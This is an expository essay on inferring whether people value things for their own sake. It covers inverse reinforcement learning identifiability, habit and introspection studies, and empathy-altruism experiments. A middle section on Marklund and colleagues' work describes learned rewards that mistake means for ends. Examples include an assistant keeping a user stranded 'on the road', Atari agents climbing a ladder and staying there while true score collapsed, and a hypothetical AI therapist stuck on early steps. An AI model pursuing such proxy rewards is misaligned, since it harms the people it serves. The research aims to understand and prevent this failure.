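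In each round, the experimenter pairs up the states that could still be the best, and the person chooses, for all the pairs at once, between staying in one state and moving to the other. Each round halves the number of candidates, so ten rounds are enough for a thousand states. The same procedure finds the worst state. For each remaining state, the experimenter then offers a choice between that state for certain and a gamble between the best and the worst. Ben's best state is company, at 10, and his worst is the dog with nothing to follow, at 0. He will give up television, which is worth 5, for the gamble if the chance of company is better than a half. Anna's best state is the dog, at 9, and she will give up television if the chance of the dog is better than five ninths. By finding the odds at which a person switches, the experimenter can work out the whole reward function to any accuracy,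 apart from the choice of units and zero point.

No experiment can rule out the explanation that the person cares about nothing. Amin and Singh therefore ask only for a method that gets the answer right whenever the person does care about something.

Their proof assumes that the person always chooses the best action and that rewards depend only on the state the person is in. It also needs an all-powerful experimenter, which they call unrealistic, so they also consider an experimenter who can only add walls to a maze. In one maze, an agent always takes the shortest path to a square x and passes a square y on the way. It might care only about x, or about y as well. The experimenter then adds walls that put x at least eleven steps away and y no more than four, and the agent goes to y instead. This shows that y was worth something by itself, and the distances give some idea of how much. Their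 simulations used grids of a hundred squares, with one square worth 10, five worth 1 and the rest worth nothing. The best estimate from any single maze they tried was typically still off by more than 5 on at least one square.

Cao, Cohen and Szpruch (2021), in *Identifiability in inverse reinforcement learning*, need much less control over the world. They assume a form of noisy rationality, and first count the numbers we can't learn by watching a person in one environment. If there are n states with k possible actions in each, the reward function consists of n × k numbers. The probabilities of the actions in each state add up to 1, so watching the person gives us only k − 1 independent numbers per state, or n × (k − 1) in all. That leaves n numbers unknown, however long we watch. These correspond to the value function, and Cao and colleagues prove that for any value function we choose, exactly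 one reward function fits both it and the person's conduct.

They then prove that if two people share a reward function but have different discount factors, or live in sufficiently different environments, their conduct determines that function up to an added constant, which doesn't affect any choice. Each person's value function is unknown, which gives 2n unknowns for n states. But every action in every state must have the same reward for both people, and each of these requirements gives an equation linking the unknowns.

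*Identifiability and Generalizability from Multiple Experts in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Rolland, Viano and colleagues, 2022) gives a test for whether two environments are "sufficiently different". Together they must supply 2n − 1 independent equations for the 2n unknowns, which leaves only the harmless constant undetermined. The same environment observed twice with the same discount factor supplies at most n, so another ten years of watching Anna and Ben in their old routine would tell us nothing new. A difference in patience alone is enough, but only if people's actions vary enough in where they lead.

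The choice of environments matters as well as their number. *Multi-Modal, Multi-Environment Machine Teaching for Robust Reward Learning* (2026) compares two grids that contain the same features in different layouts. Someone who learns a person's rewards in the first grid can predict what that person will do in both, but someone who learns them only in the second is left with ambiguities that can lead to wrong predictions. Similarly, if we want to know whether a dog owner values the dog itself or only the company, observing one weekend when company is available without the dog could be more informative than observing a hundred ordinary ones.

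Some preferences stay hidden in every environment. Rolland and colleagues prove that if part of the world, such as the weather, changes independently of everything else and of what anyone does, then observing any number of people will not determine the whole reward function. A dog owner who is simply happier on sunny days behaves like one who isn't, because neither can do anything about the sun. We can still tell a wish for dogs from a wish for company, but even perfect experiments would not reveal everything people like.

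These theorems are harder to apply to real people. We rarely know that two people share a reward function, so we have to watch one person in two situations and assume that their goals stayed the same. The theorems also assume that delay reduces the value of a reward by the same proportion at every step. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) notes that earlier work on identification, including Cao and colleagues', shares this assumption. Many people mind a delay more if it starts today than if it starts next month, so the theorems don't cover them.

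### What economists need to know

Economists who study careers, savings and house moves have a similar difficulty. Magnac and Thesmar proved in *Identifying Dynamic Discrete Decision Processes* (2002) that choices don't determine what people enjoy unless we also fix how strongly they discount the future, how their passing whims vary, and how much they get, now and later, from one reference option. Ben's case shows why the assumption about discounting matters. If we assume that he never looks ahead, we have to explain his evenings by saying that he enjoys the dog, as Anna does.

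A popular way to measure how far ahead a person looks is to find something that changes their expectations without changing their present enjoyment. Suppose someone hears that friends will probably be at the café after today's walk. The walk itself is no nicer than usual, so if the person is now keener to go, they must be looking ahead, and how much keener they are should show how much the future counts for them.

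Economists often cite Magnac and Thesmar for this idea, but their theorem has a different requirement, as Abbring and Daljord (2018) point out in *Identifying the Discount Factor in Dynamic Discrete Choice Models*. Magnac and Thesmar need two situations that differ in what the person can expect but agree on what they call the "current value" of an option. This is the difference in value between two plans. In the first, the person takes that option today and the standard option tomorrow, then chooses freely. In the second, the person takes the standard option on both days, then chooses freely.

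This gap depends on the future as well as the present, so it is hard to find a real event that leaves it unchanged. The popular condition is easier to meet, but Abbring and Daljord show that it generally narrows the discount factor to a few possible values rather than one. This is because discounting also affects the value of all later choices, so more than one discount factor can produce the same change in conduct. News of the friends at the café could therefore leave us with two accounts of the owner, one implying more patience than the other.

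### Rats, pellets and habits

Psychologists have a version of these tests for animals, in which they make the end unappealing and see whether the animal still performs the means. Christopher Adams and Anthony Dickinson (1981) trained hungry rats to press a lever for one kind of food pellet and gave them another kind free. They then put some rats off the food they had worked for, and others off the free food, by injecting them with lithium chloride after they ate it, which made them ill.

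When the rats could press the lever again, it delivered nothing, so they couldn't learn anything new from the results. The rats that had come to dislike the lever's pellets pressed less than those that had come to dislike the free ones. Both groups had been ill, so illness can't explain the difference. The rats apparently remembered which food the lever produced and pressed because they wanted that food, which makes pressing a means of getting it.

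But the test gives a different result after long practice. Adams (1982) compared rats that had earned 100 pellets with rats that had earned 500. After he spoiled the pellets, the first group pressed less, but the second group pressed about as much as before, even though they would no longer eat the food. The usual explanation is habit, meaning that the sight of the lever now triggered pressing directly, without any thought of food. It would be strange to say that these rats had come to value lever pressing for its own sake.

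Conduct that outlasts its purpose may show a terminal goal or only a habit. If someone who got up at seven for their dog still does so a month after the dog has died, we shouldn't conclude that they value getting up at seven for its own sake.

Elizabeth Tricomi, Bernard Balleine and John O'Doherty (2009) had people press buttons for sweets and corn chips, then let them eat one of the two until they were sick of it. After one day of training, people pressed less for the snack they had had enough of, but after three days they kept pressing for it. For years, this was the only published demonstration that longer training by itself produces such a habit in people.

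Sanne de Wit and colleagues (2018) then reported five experiments in which longer training failed to make people less flexible. Two were attempts to repeat the experiment with snacks, two had people learn to avoid something unpleasant, and one required people to hold back responses that no longer earned anything worth having.

People do still act from habit, for example when they drive to work on a Saturday by mistake. Robert Hardwick and colleagues (2019) had people practise for days pressing particular keys in response to particular symbols, and then changed some of the pairings. People pressed the right key when they had time, but often pressed the old one when they had to answer within a fraction of a second. So habit is a good explanation for what people do in a hurry or without thinking, but a poor one for paying a large vet's bill after a week of worrying about it.

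### Asking the owner

We could ask the owner whether they would still look after the dog if it brought them nothing else. They might lie, but the more interesting problem is that even an honest owner may not know the answer.

Richard Nisbett and Timothy Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, argued that people often don't know what causes their own behaviour. In one study, shoppers judged which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best. The pairs were identical, but 12 per cent of shoppers chose the leftmost pair, 17 per cent the second, 31 per cent the third and 40 per cent the rightmost. Shoppers explained their choice by the quality of the stockings. Nobody mentioned position, and almost everyone denied it could have had any effect. Nisbett and Wilson thought that people explain their own behaviour largely as an onlooker would, by applying common beliefs about why anyone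 would do such a thing. If so, a dog owner may say "because I love her" mainly because that is the usual reason for keeping a dog.

Petter Johansson, Lars Hall and colleagues (2005) asked people to explain choices they hadn't made. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. On some trials, the experimenter used sleight of hand to give people the photograph they had rejected, and asked why they had picked it. People noticed at once on only 13 per cent of these trials. Including those who said afterwards that they had suspected something, the figure was at most 26 per cent. On the other trials, people readily explained the choice, sometimes by pointing to details found only in the photograph they had rejected, such as earrings. Johansson and Hall call this choice blindness.

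Hall, Johansson and Thomas Strandberg (2012) found something similar with moral opinions, which presumably matter more to people than a choice between two strangers' faces. Their questionnaire secretly reversed two of people's answers, and 69 per cent of people accepted at least one of the reversed statements as their own view. Many went on to argue for it.

Critics have replied that such experiments show less than they seem to. Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014) suggest that the shoppers compared the stockings one pair after another and tended to favour the latest if it seemed no worse than the ones before. If so, the shoppers were right to say they had chosen by quality, and position mattered only because it determined which pair came last. Claire Petitmengin and colleagues (2013) repeated the experiment with faces, but for some choices an interviewer first helped people recall in detail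 how they had made up their minds. After these interviews, people noticed the switch in 80 per cent of cases. This suggests that people can often find out how they chose if somebody helps them, though they don't usually do so unprompted.

Nisbett and Wilson claimed only that people are bad at knowing the causes of what they do. They accepted that people know more than observers do about their own feelings, opinions and plans. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon (1980) argued that people report their thoughts fairly reliably while they are having them, but much less reliably when asked later for their reasons. We should therefore trust an owner's explanation of the last six years less than their account of what they are thinking as they sign the vet's form, or of what they would do if the dog had to live on the farm.

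A serious illness or the loss of everything a person owns breaks many links between means and ends at once, and some people say that such an event showed them what they had been living for. But afterwards they can compare their present goals only with a memory of the earlier ones, so it is hard for them to tell whether the event revealed those goals, changed them or altered their relative importance.

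Asking people about imaginary situations is easier than observing them in real disasters, but people exaggerate how much they would give. John List and Craig Gallet (2001) pooled 29 studies that compared what people said they would pay for something with what they paid when the money was real, and found that people overstated the amount about threefold on average. So an owner who says they would secretly spend £3,000 on medicine for a dog they will never see again might really spend about £1,000. Even £1,000 would be hard to explain by a wish for company or a good reputation.

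## What goes wrong when a means is taken for an end?

Mistakes about what someone values matter most when we act on them. *Misalignment from Treating Means as Ends* (Marklund, Infanger and Van Roy, 2025) gives the example of Alice, whose AI assistant learns what she likes from her choices. She chooses vegetables over ice cream. If she prefers the taste, the assistant should cook vegetables more often. But if she dislikes vegetables and eats them only for her health, it should look for a healthier kind of ice cream.

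An assistant that counts every step Alice approves of as a success can do her serious harm, even though she did choose the vegetables and we might expect it to do roughly what she would have done herself. Marklund and colleagues show that, in some circumstances, giving even a little credit to a means leads to the worst result available.

### From choices to the wrong goal

One way to teach a program what people want is to show someone pairs of short clips, such as clips of a robot at work, and ask which one they prefer. *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* (2023) describes the usual assumption that people add up the rewards in each clip and tend to choose the clip with the higher total, ignoring whatever would happen after the clip ends.

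A pair of clips in *Models of human preference for learning reward functions* (2022) suggests that people judge a clip partly by what is likely to happen after it ends. In one clip, a car speeds towards a brick wall, but the clip stops before the crash. In the other, a car escapes a crash with only a scrape. Only the second clip contains any damage, so people should prefer the first if, as is usually assumed, they judge a clip only by what happens in it. Most of us would presumably prefer the second, because we can see that the car in the first is about to crash.

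Marklund and colleagues therefore use the scoring rule from Marklund and Van Roy's earlier paper:

score of a clip = rewards during the clip + value of the state in which it ends

People are noisily rational in this model, so they usually, but not always, pick the clip with the higher score.

Marklund and colleagues prove that if people choose in this way, but the learner assumes they look only at what the clips contain, the learner can learn the value function instead of the reward function, apart from a constant that affects no decision. The proof assumes that each pair of clips shows two different single steps from the same starting state. It also assumes that the comparisons link all the states, directly or through other states, and that the learner sees an unlimited number of choices.

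Both clips start in the same state, so the reward for being there cancels out, and the clips differ only in where they end. The person compares the two end states by everything they expect to follow from them, but the learner treats this as a comparison of the rewards in the states themselves. Ben, for example, goes to the dog only for the company that comes afterwards. If he compares a clip of himself going from home to the dog with one of himself going from home to the television, he will prefer the first, although neither clip shows any company. To account for his choice, the learner assigns more reward to the dog than to the television, and so infers a reward function for Ben much like Anna's.

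This happens even if the person's expectations are false, so Alice's assistant could credit vegetables that did nothing for her health.

Longer clips contain more of the rewards themselves, so the learner recovers a mixture of reward and value. Marklund and colleagues call this conflation, and measure it by the share of value in the mixture, β (beta):

learned reward = (1 − β) × true reward + β × value

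With β at 0 the learner has the right goals, and with β at 1 it has mistaken value for reward altogether. (They also allow for a change of units and zero point.)

### A visit to a distant dog

Marklund and colleagues use an example with three states to show how much harm a small β can do. They call the states the common state, the instrumental goal and the terminal goal. We can picture them as days in the life of Clara, a woman whose old dog now lives on a distant farm.

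An ordinary day at home is worth 0 to her. If she is looking for a chance to visit the farm, each day there is a small probability, ε, that she can set off the next morning. A day on the road is unpleasant and worth −1. She can spend the next day with the dog, which is worth M (here 20), and then she has to go home and wait for another chance.

Suppose ε is 0.01. On average, Clara spends 100 days at home, one on the road and one with the dog, so she earns 20 − 1 = 19 in 102 days, or about 0.19 a day. She can't do better. If she never went anywhere she would get 0 a day, and if she set off and drove around forever she would get −1 a day, which is the worst she can do.

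Suppose an assistant now plans Clara's days. It has learned all her rewards correctly except that it values a day on the road at 1 instead of −1, perhaps because she always looked keen to set off. It calculates that going to see the dog earns 21 in 102 days, or about 0.21 a day, while staying on the road earns 1 a day. So the assistant keeps her on the road and she never sees the dog again, which leaves her worse off than if it had done nothing.

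The same mistake does no harm if chances to travel come up more often. With ε at 1/15, a full round takes 17 days on average instead of 102:

| | ε = 0.01 | ε = 1/15 |
|---|---|---|
| Clara's true average if she visits the dog | 0.19 | 1.12 |
| Clara's true average if she stays on the road | −1 | −1 |
| Assistant's estimate for visiting the dog | 0.21 | 1.24 |
| Assistant's estimate for staying on the road | 1 | 1 |
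| What the assistant does | Stays on the road | Visits the dog |

The assistant stays on the road if it thinks a day there is worth more than ε × 20 / (1 + ε) to Clara. This threshold is about 0.2 when ε is 0.01, a hundredth of what a day with the dog is worth, and 1.25 when ε is 1/15. Below the threshold, the mistake does Clara no harm. For example, an assistant that thought she was indifferent to driving would plan the same trips as one that knew she disliked it.

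If the assistant completely mistakes value for reward, a shorter wait no longer protects Clara. Value here means how much better than average she can expect things to go from a given state onwards. If we set the value of being at home to 0 and ε to 0.01, a day on the road has a value of about 18.6 and a day with the dog about 19.8. The two are close because the road leads straight to the dog. An assistant that uses these values as rewards expects 18.6 a day from staying on the road and less than 0.4 a day from going on to the farm, so it chooses to stay on the road. At ε = 1/15 the figures are about 16.8 and 2.1, and it makes the same choice.

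The assistant strands Clara even with much less confusion than this. With the numbers above, it does so once β passes about 6 per cent at ε = 0.01, or about 13 per cent at ε = 1/15. Marklund and colleagues prove for their three states that, however small the share of value in the mixture, the learner will choose the worst policy if the terminal goal is worth enough and the wait for it is long enough.

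Adding rewards for progress doesn't have to turn a means into an end. The shaping terms of Ng, Harada and Russell give a reward for entering a promising state and take it back on leaving, so staying there earns nothing extra. The assistant's mistake is to reward Clara again for every further day on the road.

### When the mistake is severe

Marklund and colleagues draw two conditions from the example. First, the person can only rarely have what they really want. Second, a means to it is available much more often and has a high value because of where it leads, but in itself is well below the person's average. Clara's case meets both, since visits to the dog are rare and she could be on the road every day.

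Someone learning to drive may dislike the lessons and take them only to pass a test, which they need to pass only once. A helper who thought the learner was fond of lessons could book one every week for years and never book the test.

The mistake about Alice is probably milder. She can be healthy every day, and eating vegetables keeps her healthy whether or not her assistant knows why she eats them, though she loses some pleasure at dinner. A friend who takes Ben for a dog lover and helps him keep the dog fit does him no harm as long as the dog keeps bringing company. So people can be wrong about each other's goals for years without anything going noticeably wrong, and they therefore have little occasion to find out.

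Designers have made this mistake when writing rewards by hand rather than learning them from people's choices. Marklund and colleagues cite a 1998 example from Jette Randløv and Preben Alstrøm, in which a program learning to ride a simulated bicycle received a reward for moving closer to a destination. The program learned to circle the destination indefinitely without arriving.

### The ladder and the ball

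Ibarz, Leike and colleagues (2018) found a similar problem with learned rewards in *Reward learning from human preferences and demonstrations in Atari*. They trained programs to play nine Atari games without access to the score. The programs learned what to aim for from an expert's games and from up to 6,800 comparisons between clips about 1.7 seconds long. The researchers then froze some of the finished reward functions and used them to train new players from scratch. In three of the games, the new players learned to raise the learned reward while their true score collapsed.

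One of the three was *Montezuma's Revenge*, in which the player needs a ladder to get to a key. The program climbed to the top rung and stayed there. Marklund and colleagues think that both of their conditions hold in this game. They think this because completing the level ends it, so the player can earn that reward only once, but can be at the top of the ladder any number of times. In the 2026 version of their paper, they add that a video of the program shows a high learned reward as it moves up the ladder, which suggests that the reward function conflated reward with value.

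The ladder example is weaker evidence about people than it looks. In most of these experiments, another program compared the clips using only the game's score. The reward functions that led to the trouble seem to have come from those experiments. If so, a person's hopes about the key can't explain the credit for climbing, because no person compared the clips. Ibarz and colleagues attribute the problem to imprecise timing. A comparison of two clips can show that one of them contained something worth points, but not when it happened, so some of the credit may go to whatever came just before.

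The human judges in the same study were contractors told to judge only the outcome they could see in each clip. In *Pong* and *Breakout*, they still cared more about hitting the ball than about scoring, although hitting the ball matters only because it leads to points. The program could therefore sometimes get better ratings by dropping the ball, because play then restarted with an easy hit. The judges also liked clips in which the player seemed to be exploring in a particular direction. They meant well, but this preference trapped programs in repetitive movements that achieved nothing.

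Ibarz and colleagues found no lasting problems like the one with the ladder when the comparisons continued throughout training, because the judge could mark down a bad habit as soon as it appeared. Alice can do the same by complaining when she is served sprouts again.

Complaints may come too late if the person relies on the helper's judgement. Marklund and colleagues imagine an AI therapist for people with obsessive compulsive disorder, who may wash their hands or check their locks over and over. Human therapists often expose such a patient to the thought that sets off the compulsion and ask them to resist it, at first for perhaps a minute and later for much longer. If the AI learned its rewards from professionals' choices between transcripts of sessions, it would probably learn to value the short early successes. Because a cured patient stops coming, which ends those successes, the AI might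 keep coaxing the patient through one-minute abstentions and never move on to longer ones.

The therapist is hypothetical, and Marklund and colleagues expect a well-meaning provider to notice and fix the problem. They worry that the therapist would then settle on another intermediate step, which would also need fixing.

They acknowledge limits to their mathematical results. Their proof that slight confusion can lead to the worst outcome applies only to the three-state example, and they leave a more general theorem to future work. They also doubt that a reward function learned in practice would be an exact mixture of reward and value, as their definition requires, though they expect people's hopes for the future to influence such a function heavily.

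### Do people judge clips this way?

The argument that people's choices between clips lead to the wrong goal depends on how people judge the clips. Marklund and colleagues present their account of this as plausible but don't test it on anyone. A rival account holds that people judge a clip by its regret, which is how far the behaviour in it falls short of the best available. *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF* (2025) contrasts this with the usual assumption that only the rewards in the clip count. The two assumptions give the same preference when both clips start in the same state, run until nothing more can happen and involve no chance, but they often give different preferences for shorter clips.

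Regret also explains why people would prefer the car that escapes with a scrape, and *Learning Optimal Advantage from Preferences and Mistaking it for Reward* argues that regret fits people's choices better than the usual assumption. But it has different consequences for Clara, because it makes another day on the road a bad decision, about 1.19 worse than driving on to the farm, even though the road is a promising place to be. An assistant that treated such judgements as rewards would count every extra day on the road as a loss and take her to the dog.

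If people judge by regret, a learner can misunderstand them and still do what they want, provided it learns the exact amounts of regret. Marklund and colleagues report that when a learner only approximated those amounts, programs that pursued what it had learned did poorly in a set of test tasks. People may also give different kinds of answer to different questions. Mark Ho and colleagues (2015) found that people who give rewards and punishments often use them to show how good an action was compared with the best one. A learner that treats those signals as the person's actual rewards could stay in states that give the person nothing.

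### Separating goals from beliefs

A learner can avoid mistaking Clara's hopes for her goals if it accounts for those hopes from the start, as Marklund and Van Roy's method does. They tested the method on two simulated people who both wanted a robot to reach the top right corner of a 25-square grid. One knew that the walls were solid, while the other believed that the grid wrapped around and so thought highly of every corner.

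The two simulated people made different choices between short sequences of moves, but the method recovered the same reward function from both. It needed roughly 15,000 choices from each to reduce the typical error to a tenth of the gap between the best and worst squares, which is more choices than any real person would make about a small grid. Learning also slowed considerably when Marklund and Van Roy multiplied a simulated person's expectations by two, four or eight, because the expectations then outweighed the rewards.

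When we don't know whether people have expectations in mind, it is safer to allow for them. If people judged only what the clips contained, the method can set the expectations to zero and still find the right rewards, whereas a learner that ignores expectations can't adjust if people do have them. But the method can fail if people judge by regret and have false beliefs. Someone who thinks the robot can pass through walls will see no fault in a robot that drives into one, and the learner may conclude that this person wants the robot to drive into walls.

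Choosing the right questions can also help. When two sequences end in the same state, the person expects the same future after both, so that expectation doesn't affect the choice. Marklund and Van Roy found that such comparisons speed up learning. We could ask Anna and Ben to choose between an hour with the dog and an hour of television, each followed by the same evening of company. Anna will choose the dog, while Ben will choose the television, which is worth 5 to him, because the dog no longer brings him anything he wouldn't have anyway.

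## Do people ever help others for the others' own sake?

Psychologists have used tests like the ones for the dog owner on people who help strangers, to find out whether psychological egoism is true. This is the thesis that everything we do ultimately aims at what we take to be our own benefit. May (2011), in *Psychological Egoism*, gives the example of Pam, who saves Jim from a burning office building. An egoist can accept that Pam wanted Jim to live and risked her life to save him, but denies that she wanted him to live for his own sake. The egoist might say she saved him because she couldn't have lived with herself otherwise, whether or not she knew that this was her reason.

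Egoism holds that people help others only to benefit themselves. Its strongest version counts feelings as well as money and praise, so people may help to enjoy the glow of having done a good deed, to avoid the guilt of refusing, or to end the discomfort of watching someone suffer. A sincere anonymous gift would refute the claim that people help only for money or praise, but not this version. John Aubrey, a seventeenth-century biographer, records that Thomas Hobbes, when asked why he had given money to a beggar, answered that the gift relieved both the beggar's distress and his own distress at seeing it. According to egoism, a man could be kind in secret all his life and never have another person's welfare as a terminal goal. The opposing view, psychological altruism, is that some people sometimes value another person's welfare for its own sake.

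### What gladness shows

Hobbes felt better after giving, but it doesn't follow that he gave in order to feel better. People are usually pleased to get what they want, and a man who didn't care about beggars at all would have had no distress to relieve. But someone may also learn that giving brings relief and start giving for that reason. We would expect Hobbes to be glad in either case, so we can't tell from his gladness which goal he had.

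Finding out what people are glad about is more informative. Daniel Batson, a psychologist at the University of Kansas, and his colleagues (1988) led people to expect a chance to spare someone electric shocks by doing a task. Some then learned that the person wouldn't get shocks after all. People who felt strong empathy were about as pleased by this news as by preventing the shocks, so they don't seem to have been seeking the satisfaction of being the rescuer.

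People who help someone they feel empathy for might be looking forward to sharing that person's relief. In 1991 Batson and colleagues tested this by asking people to help someone and telling only some of them that they would learn how things turned out. Those who felt strong empathy helped at least as readily when they didn't expect to find out.

### The mother and the pill

Yudkowsky's *Terminal Values and Instrumental Values* describes a mother who dies pushing her son out of the path of a truck. Her act is hard to explain if she only wanted to be happy. But an egoist can reply that she may have been avoiding misery, which is a better reply than the one Yudkowsky gives the philosopher in his essay. Suppose being dead is worth 0 to her and living on after watching her son die is worth −50. She would then push him clear and die even if she cared only about how she felt.

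As with the dog owner and the drug, we could tell the two motives apart by offering her a pill that would make her falsely believe he had survived. Letting the truck hit him and taking the pill would make sense only if all she wanted was to escape grief.

Nobody can offer a mother this pill, but people who see a stranger suffering can often do something roughly equivalent by walking away and no longer thinking about it.

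### Watching Elaine

Batson's main idea, the empathy-altruism hypothesis, is that empathy for someone in need gives people an ultimate desire for that person's welfare. He uses "empathy" to mean feelings directed at the person in need, such as sympathy, compassion and tenderness, as opposed to being upset or alarmed oneself. Egoists agree that empathy makes people more likely to help, but many say, as Hobbes did, that this is because empathy is unpleasant and helping ends it.

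In 1981 Batson, Bruce Duncan and colleagues tested the two explanations on 44 women students. Each watched what she thought was a live closed-circuit broadcast of another student, Elaine, who was working at a task and clearly suffering from electric shocks given at random moments. In fact, Elaine was working with the experimenters and the broadcast was a recording. After the second trial, Elaine told the assistant that a childhood trauma had left her unusually sensitive to shocks, and the assistant suggested that the observer might take her place.

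To influence empathy, the experimenters gave each student a questionnaire about values and interests that Elaine had supposedly filled in. Her answers were either very like the student's own or very different, because people tend to feel more for those who resemble them. The experimenters also told some students that if they refused, they could leave, and told others that if they refused, they would have to watch eight more trials.

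If the students wanted to end their own discomfort, most of those who could leave should have left, however much they felt for Elaine. If empathy made them want Elaine to be all right, leaving would not have achieved that.

| Elaine's answers | If the student refuses | Egoist prediction | Altruist prediction | Offered to take her place |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Different | She can leave | Few help | Few help | 2 of 11 (18%) |
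| Different | She watches eight more trials | Many help | Many help | 7 of 11 (64%) |
| Similar | She can leave | Few help | Many help | 10 of 11 (91%) |
| Similar | She watches eight more trials | Many help | Many help | 9 of 11 (82%) |

The predictions differ only for students who resembled Elaine and could leave, and ten of those eleven offered to take the shocks. Among students who could leave but were unlike her, two of eleven offered. If similarity made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance in only about two of a thousand experiments. The effect of having to stay is less certain. Among students unlike Elaine, seven of eleven offered when they had to stay, compared with two of eleven when they could leave. If having to stay made no difference, a gap that large would appear by chance in about eight of a hundred experiments.

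Similarity could also have affected the students in other ways, for example by making them hope for Elaine's friendship. Miho Toi and Batson (1982) therefore used instructions to vary empathy. They played students an interview with Carol, who had broken both legs in a car accident and was behind in her course. They asked some students to imagine how Carol felt and others to concentrate on the information. Some students expected to see Carol in their own class the following week, while others could easily avoid being reminded of her problem because she would be studying at home.

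Among the students who concentrated on the information, 33 per cent offered to help Carol catch up if they wouldn't see her again, and 76 per cent if they would. Among those who imagined her feelings, 71 and 81 per cent offered. The pattern was much the same as with Elaine, in groups about twice as large.

But someone who walks away from Elaine may go on thinking about her. Doris, Stich and colleagues (2025), in *Empirical Approaches to Altruism*, ask whether you would expect to stop worrying about your mother if you left her in grave distress. If the students who felt most for Elaine expected her to stay on their minds, leaving would have brought them little relief, and an egoist would also predict that they would help.

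Eric Stocks and colleagues (2009) tested this by varying how easy people thought it would be to stop thinking about the person in need. This is closer to the mother's pill than letting people leave. Empathy was still associated with more helping when people thought they could easily forget the person. So at least in situations like these, a wish to escape unpleasant thoughts doesn't seem to explain why empathic people help.

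### Sadness

Robert Cialdini and colleagues (1987) proposed a different selfish motive. In their view, empathy makes people sad, and they help because they have learned that helping cheers them up. This would explain why the students who felt empathy for Elaine didn't leave, since leaving wouldn't have made them less sad.

Cialdini and colleagues first tried to cheer people up before they had a chance to help. After people had seen the victim's distress, but before anyone asked them to help, the researchers gave some of them money or praise. Those with high empathy then helped less than others with high empathy who had received nothing. In a second experiment, the researchers gave people a harmless drink and told some of them that it was a drug that would keep their mood from changing for a while. Even with high empathy, these people were less willing to help, as we would expect if people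 help in order to feel better.

David Schroeder and colleagues (1988) also used a drug that supposedly froze people's moods, but found no reliable drop in helping among people with high empathy. Batson and colleagues (1989) told some participants that they would soon see something that would cheer them up whether or not they helped. People who wanted only to cheer up would then have had no need to help, but participants with high empathy helped about as much as similar participants who hadn't been told this.

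Dovidio, Allen and Schroeder (1990) told people about a young woman with two different problems and had them imagine how she felt about one of them. This made people more willing to help her, but only with that problem. Someone who wanted to feel better by doing a good deed could have done so by helping with either problem.

A reward given between seeing the need and hearing the request may also distract people. If so, Cialdini's first experiment would show only that empathy fades when people start thinking about something else. His second experiment doesn't have this weakness, so the case against the sadness explanation depends mostly on later studies that did not find the same result.

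### Blame

People may also help because they fear what others will think of them, and they may expect harsher judgment for ignoring somebody who plainly deserves sympathy. Jim Fultz, Batson and colleagues (1986) tested this by having participants read two notes from Janet Arnold, a lonely first-year student from another state. Some participants tried to read the notes as objectively as possible, while others tried to imagine how she felt. They then had an unexpected chance to spend time with her, supposedly for a study of how friendships develop.

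In one version, the experimenter had read Janet's notes and would see the participant's answer, and Janet would learn of a refusal. In the other, the notes and the reply travelled in sealed envelopes to keep them secret, and Janet would never know that anyone had considered meeting her. In both versions, people who imagined Janet's feelings offered her more time than people who tried to be objective. If those who imagined her feelings had wanted only to avoid looking bad, the difference should have disappeared when the answer was secret.

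People can still feel guilty about refusing to help, even if nobody else knows. Batson and colleagues (1988) therefore gave people a good excuse for refusing, such as the knowledge that most of those asked before them had refused. The excuses reduced helping less among people with high empathy than among people with low empathy, which suggests that those with high empathy weren't helping mainly to avoid guilt.

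Doris and colleagues point out that sealed envelopes can't hide anything from God. If people expect God to punish them more severely for ignoring someone they pity, this would explain the results with both Janet and Elaine. Researchers could test this, for instance by comparing people who hold such beliefs with people who don't, but Doris and colleagues find that nobody has done so systematically.

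### Oneness

In 1997 Cialdini and colleagues suggested that people who feel empathy come to see something of themselves in the other person. If they no longer clearly distinguish themselves from that person, we can't say they are helping somebody else rather than themselves.

They called this feeling oneness. To measure it, they showed people seven pairs of circles that overlapped to different degrees and asked which pair best described their relationship with the person in need. They also asked to what extent people would use "we" to describe themselves and that person. In three studies, oneness predicted how much help people would give, and empathy did not improve the prediction once the researchers controlled for oneness.

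Batson, Karen Sager and colleagues responded in the same year with two experiments designed to avoid what they saw as flaws in Cialdini's methods. They measured oneness in several ways, including how differently people rated themselves and the other person on a list of traits, and found that empathy did affect helping. But Jon Maner, Cialdini and others (2002) again found no link between empathy and helping once they had adjusted for sadness and oneness. This kind of adjustment is hard to interpret because people usually feel more empathy for those they are close to, and a questionnaire may not cleanly separate empathy from closeness.

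Even if Cialdini is right about what predicts helping, that may not make helping selfish. Doris and colleagues distinguish being similar to someone from being the same person. A woman of 30 who saves for her old age is looking after herself, even if she will be very different at 70. But someone who picks two heavily overlapping circles to represent herself and her sister presumably still knows that they are two people. She seems to be reporting closeness, which may be one of the things that make people want others to be well.

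### How well do the findings hold up?

Most of these experiments used small groups of students, and many small psychology experiments from this period have failed when others repeated them. William McAuliffe and colleagues (2018) found clear support for the link between empathy and helping in a preregistered online study of 680 people. Egoists accept that link, though, and the stronger evidence against them is that empathic people help even when they could easily leave, keep their refusal secret or cheer up without helping. That evidence still comes largely from the older studies.

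McAuliffe also found that a common method of inducing empathy, telling people to imagine how someone feels, did little or nothing to increase it, while telling them to stay objective reduced it. A meta-analysis that he and other colleagues published in 2020 came to the same conclusion. So in experiments like the one with Carol, the unusual group may have been the students who concentrated on the information. These experiments still validly compare more empathy with less, but many people seem to feel for someone in trouble unless somebody tells them not to.

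### Paying to leave

Economists have studied how much people would give if they could avoid being asked. In *What you don't know won't hurt me*, Dana, Cain and Dawes (2006) had 40 students play the dictator game. Each got $10 to divide with another student in the room, who had to accept the split. Nobody knew who their partner was. A third of the dictators decided to give nothing, 30 per cent decided to give half, and the average gift was $2.40.

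Before the other students had heard anything about the game, the experimenters made the dictators a second offer. A dictator could take $9 and end the game, and the other student would then get nothing and never know there had been anything to share.

This is a poor offer for anyone who cares only about who gets how much. A selfish dictator does better by keeping all $10, and one who cares about the other student can keep the same $9 and give away $1. Yet 11 of the 40 accepted, and nine of those had been planning to give something. If they had wanted the other student to have the money, they wouldn't have given up a dollar to leave that student with nothing.

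In a second study, the experimenters kept some dictators' gifts secret by adding them to the other student's pay for a different task. Almost nobody paid to leave this version of the game. So most people who paid to leave the ordinary game were apparently trying to avoid disappointing the other student, even though that student would never learn their name.

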